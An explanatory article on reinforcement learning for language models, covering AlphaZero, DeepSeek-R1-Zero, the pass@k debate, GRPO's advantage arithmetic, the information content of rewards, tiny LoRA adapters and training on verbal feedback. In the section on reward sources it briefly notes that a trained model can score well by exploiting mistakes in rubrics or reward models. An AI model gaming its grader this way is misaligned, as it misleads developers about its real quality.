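AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training on games generated by 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. At Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It examined only 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. During training, it also discovered on its own the 12 chess openings that people play most often.

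*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method throughout but trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play shogi.

### Why games suit this method

Go suited DeepMind's network particularly well because its rules are the same all over the board, a move consists of placing one stone, and every game has a winner. Chess and shogi have none of these features, since pawns move only forwards and many games are drawn. AlphaZero mastered both anyway, so the method does not depend on these features.

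Two other features matter more. A computer can simulate a game exactly, with very little computation, as often as the learner needs. Self-play also always provides an opponent of the right strength. A learner guessing its way through a ten-step problem scores zero almost every time, but when two players move at random in Go, one of them still wins, so even a complete beginner gets both good and bad results to learn from.

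Language is more like the ten-step problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model has far more possible actions than a Go program. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token answers. A model with random weights would almost never write a readable sentence, let alone one that earned a reward. Language models therefore start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token of human text.

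### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that helps to show what reward adds to pretraining (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it to imitate worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a verifiably correct final answer and one for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Neither part depended on how the model reasoned. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm made the better ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, the model learned from about 5.3 million answers.

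On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and gave its most common answer. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

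DeepSeek-R1-Zero did less well outside the reasoning problems it had trained on. It mixed English and Chinese, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions. DeepSeek then built DeepSeek-R1, using worked examples and learned scores for helpfulness and safety as well as checkable rewards. R1 scored 83.3% on the same test. But it was hardly better than R1-Zero on the AIME, where it scored 79.8%, and it was worse on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.8%. In mathematics and science, training with the simple reward alone had worked about as well as the longer process. The longer process did help with programming, even though tests can check the answers there too. On one set of coding problems, R1 solved 65.9% and R1-Zero 50.0%.

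R1-Zero did not learn from reward alone. Its base model was first trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that this training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

### Whether reward adds new abilities

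DeepSeek presented R1-Zero as having developed new ways of reasoning on its own. Yue and colleagues argue that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what it can do at all.

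To reduce the effect of luck, they have the model write n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number of correct ones, c. They then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong. With four answers, of which one is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

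In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives its scores in per cent.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
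| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the model trained with reward was nearly three times as likely as the original to succeed in a single attempt, but the original solved more of them when each model had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in larger models and in tests of coding and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the original Qwen model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained with reward solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

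A simple explanation is that the training algorithm compares a model's answers to the same question with each other, so it has nothing to reinforce if they are all wrong. If some are right, it makes those more likely, and the model may stop trying unusual approaches that occasionally worked on other problems. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model did not have this limitation. It beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

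The study's results are good evidence that reward did not extend what these models could do, but weaker evidence that it made them less capable. On new problems, the trained model scored 5 points lower than the original at 256 attempts, but three other training algorithms in the same study slightly raised that score. The trained model also scored 18 points higher at one attempt, so it is much better for a user who cannot check 256 answers.

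### Replies to the sceptics

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Given enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and base models may do this more often than models trained on reward. They therefore count an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and use another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained on reward beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

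They also prove that rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning, provided that good reasoning leads to correct answers more often than bad reasoning does. Suppose a model reasons well on 20% of its attempts, and good reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and bad reasoning 30%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. On average, attempts with good reasoning score 0.48 above this and those with bad reasoning score 0.12 below it, so training makes good reasoning more common.

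The theorem explains why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning, but it assumes that the model already reasons well some of the time. Guessing cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. They also read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly from a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

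A more controlled experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

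On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But when the researchers trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on problems longer than any in pretraining, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard. Reward can therefore extend what a model can do, as long as it trains on problems that it can solve, but only occasionally.

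The researchers also tested whether the models could apply their skills in a new setting, such as teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. The models needed some human-style material from the new setting to do this, but very little. Reinforcement learning transferred the skill, even to problems with 20 operations, when simple problems in the new setting made up 1% of the pretraining text, but it failed when they made up 0.1% or none.

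In long tasks, better reliability can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete 20 steps in a row about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will complete all 20 in 36% of attempts. The model can then do a task that was practically impossible for it before, even though training only made it better at steps it already knew.

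Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this idea on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, then gave the model worked solutions to 20 of them before applying reinforcement learning. They ran the whole cycle three times. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the solutions came from a teacher, so the improvement was not due to reward alone. The result suggests that a few written examples can help a model improve where reward gives it nothing to learn from.

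Most of these studies use models with no more than 32 billion weights, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. A larger model with broader pretraining will occasionally solve problems that a smaller one never does, so reinforcement learning has more correct answers to reward. We therefore cannot infer from these studies where the limit is for the largest systems of 2026, which also train on far more varied tasks.

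### The "Era of Experience" forecast

In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton called for AI development to move from training on human knowledge to building systems that learn from their own experience, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. These systems would keep adapting to their environment for months or years, and would use world models, internal simulations that let them predict the results of their actions.

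The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports the main prediction of Silver and Sutton's essay, that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. They expect this experience to eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems, since human writing is finite and an agent gains new data as long as it acts. Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge.

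Both sides in the dispute over reasoning cite the essay. Wen and colleagues cite it for the hope that models trained on checkable rewards could keep improving through exploration. Yue and colleagues cite it when they suggest that models need repeated interaction with an environment, not just one score for each answer.

The forecast is plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts. It is much less certain where experience is slow or expensive. AlphaZero could play a game of chess in moments, but a company may need years to learn whether a new drug or business plan works. An agent could practise in a world model instead, but it would have to learn that model first, and errors in the model could teach it the wrong behaviour. AlphaZero avoided this problem because it was given the exact rules of chess. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed acknowledge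 a version of this difficulty in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Google and the British state's AI fund. Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that develops knowledge for itself without first working through billions of human examples. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. In September, it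 hired six more people as cofounders. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company plans to use the same methods as DeepMind's game-playing programs.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, they want algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a dim light bulb uses. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes the low-power agent as something the lab hopes to create one day.

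The two founders seem to disagree about how much is missing. Silver is building on methods that worked in games. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework it thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This fits his earlier remark that reward is enough "for the problem", since a good reward does not help a learner that cannot use it.

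Sutton also argues that generative AI cannot make real discoveries, because it imitates well but cannot evaluate what it produces. This criticism is fair for a model that has only had pretraining, but less so for one like R1-Zero, which learned from a program that evaluated its answers.

News reports about both companies describe plans, funding and staff rather than experimental results. Investors evidently find the idea promising, but neither company has yet given outsiders much evidence to judge it by.

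### The case for combining pretraining with reward

Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can go a long way, according to The Decoder. The leading chatbots of 2026 support this view to some extent, because their abilities come from both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and enough skill to earn some reward, and reward then makes it more reliable. No system that learned from reward alone, starting from random weights as AlphaZero did, has reached a similar breadth.

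This supports the weaker claim in *Reward is enough* better than the stronger one. Reward can improve a wide range of reasoning without anyone specifying how to reason, but so far it has done so in models that had already learned a great deal by prediction. Pretraining gives the model the right answer at every step, so if it counted as reinforcement learning, with each correct prediction treated as a reward, it would be hard to say what the claim still ruled out.

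Silver's best counterargument comes from Go. AlphaGo needed human games to get started, but after eight hours of learning without them, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Human data may be just as dispensable in other fields. But DeepMind could discard the human games because self-play gives even a beginner regular wins and losses. A system that started without human data in medicine or law would need some other source of early rewards.

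## How a number trains a language model, and how much it tells it

A language model learns from reward by answering the same question many times and becoming more likely to repeat the answers that scored above average. A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit of information, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. A pretrained model can still improve a great deal on very few bits, although some researchers conclude from this count that reward is a very inefficient way to train.

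### From a score to a change in weights

Training repeats four steps. The model writes an answer, one token at a time. A checker or grader gives the answer a reward. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected reward, to get the answer's advantage. It then changes the weights to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

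The formula for the last step is the policy gradient:

∇J = average of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here J is the expected reward, x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, Aₜ is that token's advantage, and π is the probability the model gave that token, given everything before it. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The average is over answers the model writes itself.

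The expected reward J is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability π(y) times its reward R(y). Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y), this is the average of R(y) ∇ log π(y), which the algorithm can estimate from a sample of answers. The formula sums over t because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward makes the estimate less noisy. It leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

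Suppose that partway through a solution the model gives "multiply" a probability of 20% and "add" 80%, computing these probabilities from a raw score for each token. It picks "multiply", and the answer gets an advantage of 1.73. If the algorithm could adjust the two scores directly, an update with a step size of 0.1 would raise the probability of "multiply" to about 25%. With an advantage of −0.58, the same update would lower it to about 19%. Real updates are much smaller and change weights that also affect every other token and question.

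### GRPO on eight attempts

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, gets its baseline by training a second network to predict the reward. This network is usually about as large as the language model itself. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid the extra computation. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and uses the average reward of those answers as the baseline.

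Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are, is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. GRPO also limits how much an update can gain from changing any token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

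If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the reward does not change the weights. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the strength of the update is exactly the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This strength multiplies a direction that points from the average wrong attempt towards the average right one.

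| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Strength of update | Strength without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The model often learns nothing from a group. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. Using measured pass rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Another algorithm, DAPO, discards such groups and samples replacements, but the model has already used computing time to generate the discarded attempts.

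The last column of the table describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. With the division, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets an update 66% as strong as one it solves half the time. Without the division, the update is 44% as strong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the extra weight on very hard and very easy problems a difficulty bias. It also points out that GRPO divides by the length of each answer, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is penalized half as much per token as one of 1,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers may therefore have grown longer partly because of the formula, not because its reasoning improved.

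These details seem to matter little in short runs on small models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on school mathematics problems for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and the standard method reached 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs.

### Where the number comes from

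The simplest source is a verifiable reward, which is cheap and consistent but works only for tasks whose results a program can check.

No program can reliably tell a good letter of condolence from a bad one. For tasks like this, developers often train a reward model, a network that reads a question and an answer and produces a score. People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one, so the training data usually consists of pairs in which somebody has picked the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns scores into predictions about these choices:

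P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

As with utilities, the zero point of these scores is arbitrary, so only the differences between them matter. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO suits reward models because it also compares answers to the same question. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people's preferences are consistent. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Like any scalar reward, it cannot represent circular preferences.

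A developer can also write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have another language model use it to grade answers. For a medical question, an answer might get 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the correct dose and 2 for a warning about side effects. An answer that lacks only the warning gets 8 out of 10, or a reward of 0.8. The judging model may write a page of reasons, but the training algorithm uses only the total. Rubrics and reward models both estimate quality, and the model being trained can learn to score well by exploiting mistakes in those estimates.

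### How much information a reward contains

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, the result of an attempt contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when half of attempts pass, 0.81 bits when a quarter do, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A model that nearly always fails learns little from one more failure. A rare success contains much more information, about 6.6 bits at a pass rate of 1%, but the model needs 100 attempts on average to get one.

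In the ten-step problem with four choices at each step, the full solution contains 20 bits, two for each choice. A blind guess passes about once in a million attempts, so each mark contains only about 0.00002 bits on average.

Pretraining provides far more information than reward does, because the model is given the correct next token every time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the two in bits per sample, using a model that is learning to continue "The sky is". In pretraining, the model is shown that the next word is "blue". With reward alone, it tries "halcyon", then "serendipity", and learns only that each is wrong. If it starts with a probability of one in 100,000 for "blue", the right answer provides 16.6 bits, while a pass-or-fail mark provides about 0.0002. The two provide equal information when the model is right half the time. Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the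 pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computing. Reward therefore provides almost no information for most of the training it takes to get from one in 100,000 to one in two.

The philosopher Toby Ord extends the comparison to whole answers in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token of text provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, and an agent on a long task might write a million. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

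Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may not use all the information it receives. Some information is also worth more than the rest, since knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded matters more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Partial credit can raise the limit, because a program graded on ten tests has 11 possible scores, which can carry up to 3.5 bits. Ord hypothesizes, plausibly, that the lack of information makes models improve greatly on the tasks they train on but little elsewhere. Developers can partly compensate by training on more kinds of task.

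If the count matters in practice, training should go faster when the model passes about half its attempts. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the pass rate near half. When only one or two of eight attempts succeeded, they replayed the beginning of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there. When six or seven succeeded, they replayed the beginning of a failed one. They left the replayed tokens out of the update, so the model learned only from the tokens it generated after them.

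On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a 14-billion-weight model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and a 32-billion-weight model took 173 hours instead of 268. Part of this time was saved because the replayed text did not have to be generated. That hardly helped a small mathematics model, but it still needed only 110 training steps instead of 211. These results are good evidence that the pass rate affects the speed of learning, though Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to measure how much they vary. The method needs at least one success to replay, so it cannot help with problems that the model never solves.

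### Storing the result in 13 numbers

If rewards provide so few bits, a small change to a model should be able to hold everything it learns from them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, tests this idea. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable tables to each large table of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which has about 16.8 million weights, the smallest version trains only 8,192 numbers.

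Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA, with 3 million trainable weights, matched the accuracy of training all 8 billion weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports similar findings from other teams, including a 1.5-billion-weight model whose reasoning improved substantially after about $9 of training.

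In the argument behind the test, each update is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The algorithm can compute that gradient without knowing the reward, so only the advantage contains new information about the reward, and it cannot contain more than its own entropy. Thinking Machines Lab says that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An agent that also learned to predict what it observes could learn much more from each attempt.

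The result fits the count but is not a very strict test of it. The adapter had nearly ten times as many trainable numbers as there were bits to store, so it would have passed even if training had absorbed several times more information than the theory allows. The lab also predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, counting one bit for each of its 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero was also rewarded for format, so if both rewards were pass-or-fail, the limit was closer to 1.6 bits per attempt.

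Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a much stricter test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They shrank the adapter to 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, which controlled fixed random changes throughout the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems, going through the set three times with four attempts per problem each time. The 90,000 rewards could have contained up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could store only 208. Accuracy still rose from 76% to 91%. With an adapter of the same size trained to imitate written solutions, accuracy reached only 83%.

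The 15-point gain probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. Morris and colleagues cite another team's result in which the same model scores 88.2% on these problems without further training, so part of the gain may have come from learning the expected format. Harder tests give better evidence of learning. Across six sets of mathematics problems, a 13-number adapter raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. But Llama models barely improved with fewer than five numbers, and reached 85% on the school problems with 500. Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, and nobody knows whether such small adapters would work outside mathematics.

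### Why a few bits can be enough

The most likely explanation is that pretraining has already supplied most of the ability, and reward only has to select it. If a model has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem, picking the best one takes about 10 bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a simple example. Choosing the best of eight finished training runs adds at most 3 bits of information, yet the chosen run may score much higher than the others.

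Studies of what reinforcement learning changes inside a model support this explanation. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that one simple component of the weight change recovers the trained model's reasoning preferences by adjusting a small set of critical tokens. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern of sparse corrections in models trained with three different algorithms.

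The information in a reward is also more relevant to success. A written solution of 500 tokens may contain about 500 bits, but many of them concern details such as whether the writer put "so" or "therefore". Imitating the solution gives a model no way to separate the details that matter from the rest. When the model is rewarded for its own answers, useful features tend to occur in the successful ones, and the effects of other features cancel out over many attempts. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why reward worked better than imitation with such a small adapter. However, the solutions they used for imitation did not come from the model itself, and they accept that imitating its own answers might have produced different results.

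*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that replies to Ord and Patel, makes a similar argument and goes further by arguing against counting bits per token. Its evidence is that a model trained to imitate its own successful answers usually improves less than one trained with policy gradients, although imitation provides a target for every token. But the model wrote those answers, so they contain nothing new apart from the fact that they passed. *sft v rl* (2025) notes that filtering attempts this way brings the information back to a fixed amount per attempt. The comparison therefore doesn't conflict with the count, and imitation may do worse because it ignores the failures.

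According to the blog post, Patel is right that the small number of bits in a reward still limits what reward can do. Developers therefore often train the model on text that resembles the task before they apply reward, a stage called "mid-training".

### What makes numbers useful

Numbers can be averaged. If each grader's score is typically off by 2 points and the errors are independent, the average of 16 scores is typically off by 0.5. Sixteen written critiques can't be averaged in a comparable way, especially if they disagree. Averaging also lets an algorithm combine thousands of attempts into a single update, in which most of the luck in individual attempts cancels out.

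Numbers also make it easy to compare attempts. GRPO relies on this when it subtracts a group's mean, and so does a developer choosing between two versions of a model.

The policy gradient can maximise a reward directly, however that reward is calculated. The formula uses the gradient of the model's own probabilities, which is always available, and never the gradient of the reward. The number can therefore come from a compiler, a chess engine or a customer's decision to buy. A program can mark millions of attempts at little expense, all by the same standard.

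A learner does not have to understand the number. AlphaZero's network could not have read a comment on its endgame, but it could learn from a 1 or a −1. This matters early in training, when a model may be unable to follow advice. The grader needs to recognise success but doesn't need to know how to do the task, so the learner can become better than anyone who could have taught it.

The drawback is that a number omits the reasons for the score. An essay with good evidence and poor structure may get the same 0.5 as one with poor evidence and good structure. A model can still learn what separates good essays from bad ones, but only from the scores of many essays.

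### Working out which steps mattered

When each answer gets one reward, GRPO gives every token in the answer the same credit. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, call this the central bottleneck, because the reward does not show which tokens helped. A correct step in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it. *RLFR* (2025) makes the same criticism of rewards for final answers, although it describes them as robust against reward hacking.

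Over many attempts, much of this error cancels out. In the group with two right attempts and six wrong ones, a phrase that appears in all eight gets a total push of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is 0 apart from rounding. A step that appears in both right attempts and only two of the wrong ones gets a total push of about 2.3. These totals are rough, since the same words can affect the weights differently in different answers. A useless phrase may also appear in both right attempts by chance, so the algorithm needs many groups to separate useful steps from lucky ones.

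*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) derives how much credit each step should get. When the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, a step's advantage is the change it makes to the probability of success. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving an equation. Restating the problem leaves the chance at 30%, a clever substitution raises it to 80%, a sign error lowers it to 10%, and the final answer is wrong. The advantages of the four steps are 0, +0.5, −0.7 and −0.1. They add up to −0.3, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial 0.3 probability of success. GRPO would give all four steps the same negative advantage.

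These probabilities are hard to estimate. PPO's second network can learn to do it, but it takes a lot of memory and computing, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the only reward comes after the last one. Another method is to restart the model several times from each step and count how often it succeeds. With eight restarts from each of ten steps, evaluating one attempt requires 80 partial attempts. The estimates are still rough, because eight restarts are too few to distinguish a 50% chance of success from a 60% chance.

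Developers can also train a process reward model to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* used one with GRPO, giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for the current step and all later ones. Ten steps marked right or wrong can provide up to 10 bits instead of 1, and a good start can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. But someone has to label the steps or run many restarts to produce the training data, and Patel cites DeepSeek's own account of how hard it has been to make such scores useful. Unlike a program that checks the final answer, a process reward model can also become outdated and need retraining, because the language model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained to score. DeepSeek retrained its reward model on new answers mixed with 10% of the old data.

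## Training on feedback in words

A comment such as "correct, but twice as long as it needs to be" contains more information than a score of 7 out of 10, but the policy gradient can use only the score. Since 2025, several research teams have designed algorithms that use the comment itself to change a model's weights. Some match or beat GRPO, but nearly all still use a score somewhere, and the size of the gain depends on who writes the comment and how the algorithm uses it.

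### Three objections to scores

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, make three objections to turning feedback into a single number, one of which is that it loses information. "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although the first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

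Another objection is that much feedback has no obvious score. Users write things like "I'm so happy" or "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", and any rule for converting these into numbers is partly arbitrary. Luo and colleagues also object that scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A model can earn praise more easily for a simple sum than for a difficult program, so training on both may give it unbalanced rewards.

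The loss of information is the strongest objection, since it follows from counting the bits in a reward. Words can be ambiguous too. Training on the comment leaves the language model to interpret it, which may work better than a fixed rule but is harder to inspect. The objection about scales is weaker against GRPO, which rescales the scores for each question, so scores of 2 and 4 on one question have the same effect as 20 and 40 on another.

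### Prompting a model with praise

Luo and colleagues propose an alternative called the feedback-conditional policy. They collect a model's answers to many questions, along with a comment on each answer. They then put the comment before the question and train the model to predict the answer, so the model learns what kinds of answers get which comments. After training, a user can put praise such as "correct and clear" before a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that usually gets that praise. Bad answers are also useful training data, because the model learns from them what kinds of answers get criticized.

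Luo and colleagues took the idea from image generators. A generator trained on captioned pictures of bananas on tables and men on surfboards can draw a banana on a surfboard. Similarly, a model trained on some answers praised as correct and others praised as concise might produce an answer that is both, even if such answers were rare in its training data.

Training maximises the average of log π(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer and c the comment. With enough data, the model approaches

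P(y | x, c) ∝ π₀(y | x) × p(c | x, y),

where π₀ is the starting model, p is the probability that the reviewer writes c about the answer, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the starting model writes a careless answer 60% of the time, a decent one 30% and an excellent one 10%, and the reviewer praises these answers 10%, 40% and 90% of the time. The products are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09, which add up to 0.27. Dividing each by 0.27 gives the new probabilities, about 22%, 44% and 33%. The excellent answer is now more than three times as likely as before, but the decent one is still the most common because the starting model favoured it.

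In a second stage, called bootstrapping, the model answers questions with praise in its prompt, and a reviewer comments on the answers. Training then pairs each answer with the reviewer's comment instead of the original praise, so the model learns to associate poor answers with criticism.

Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the reviewer. The reviewer received the correct final answer and could state whether Qwen2.5-7B's answer matched, but it was instructed not to point out where the mistakes were. It also scored each answer from 0 to 10. As one baseline, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these scores with GRPO. The other baseline was rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own correct answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

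| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
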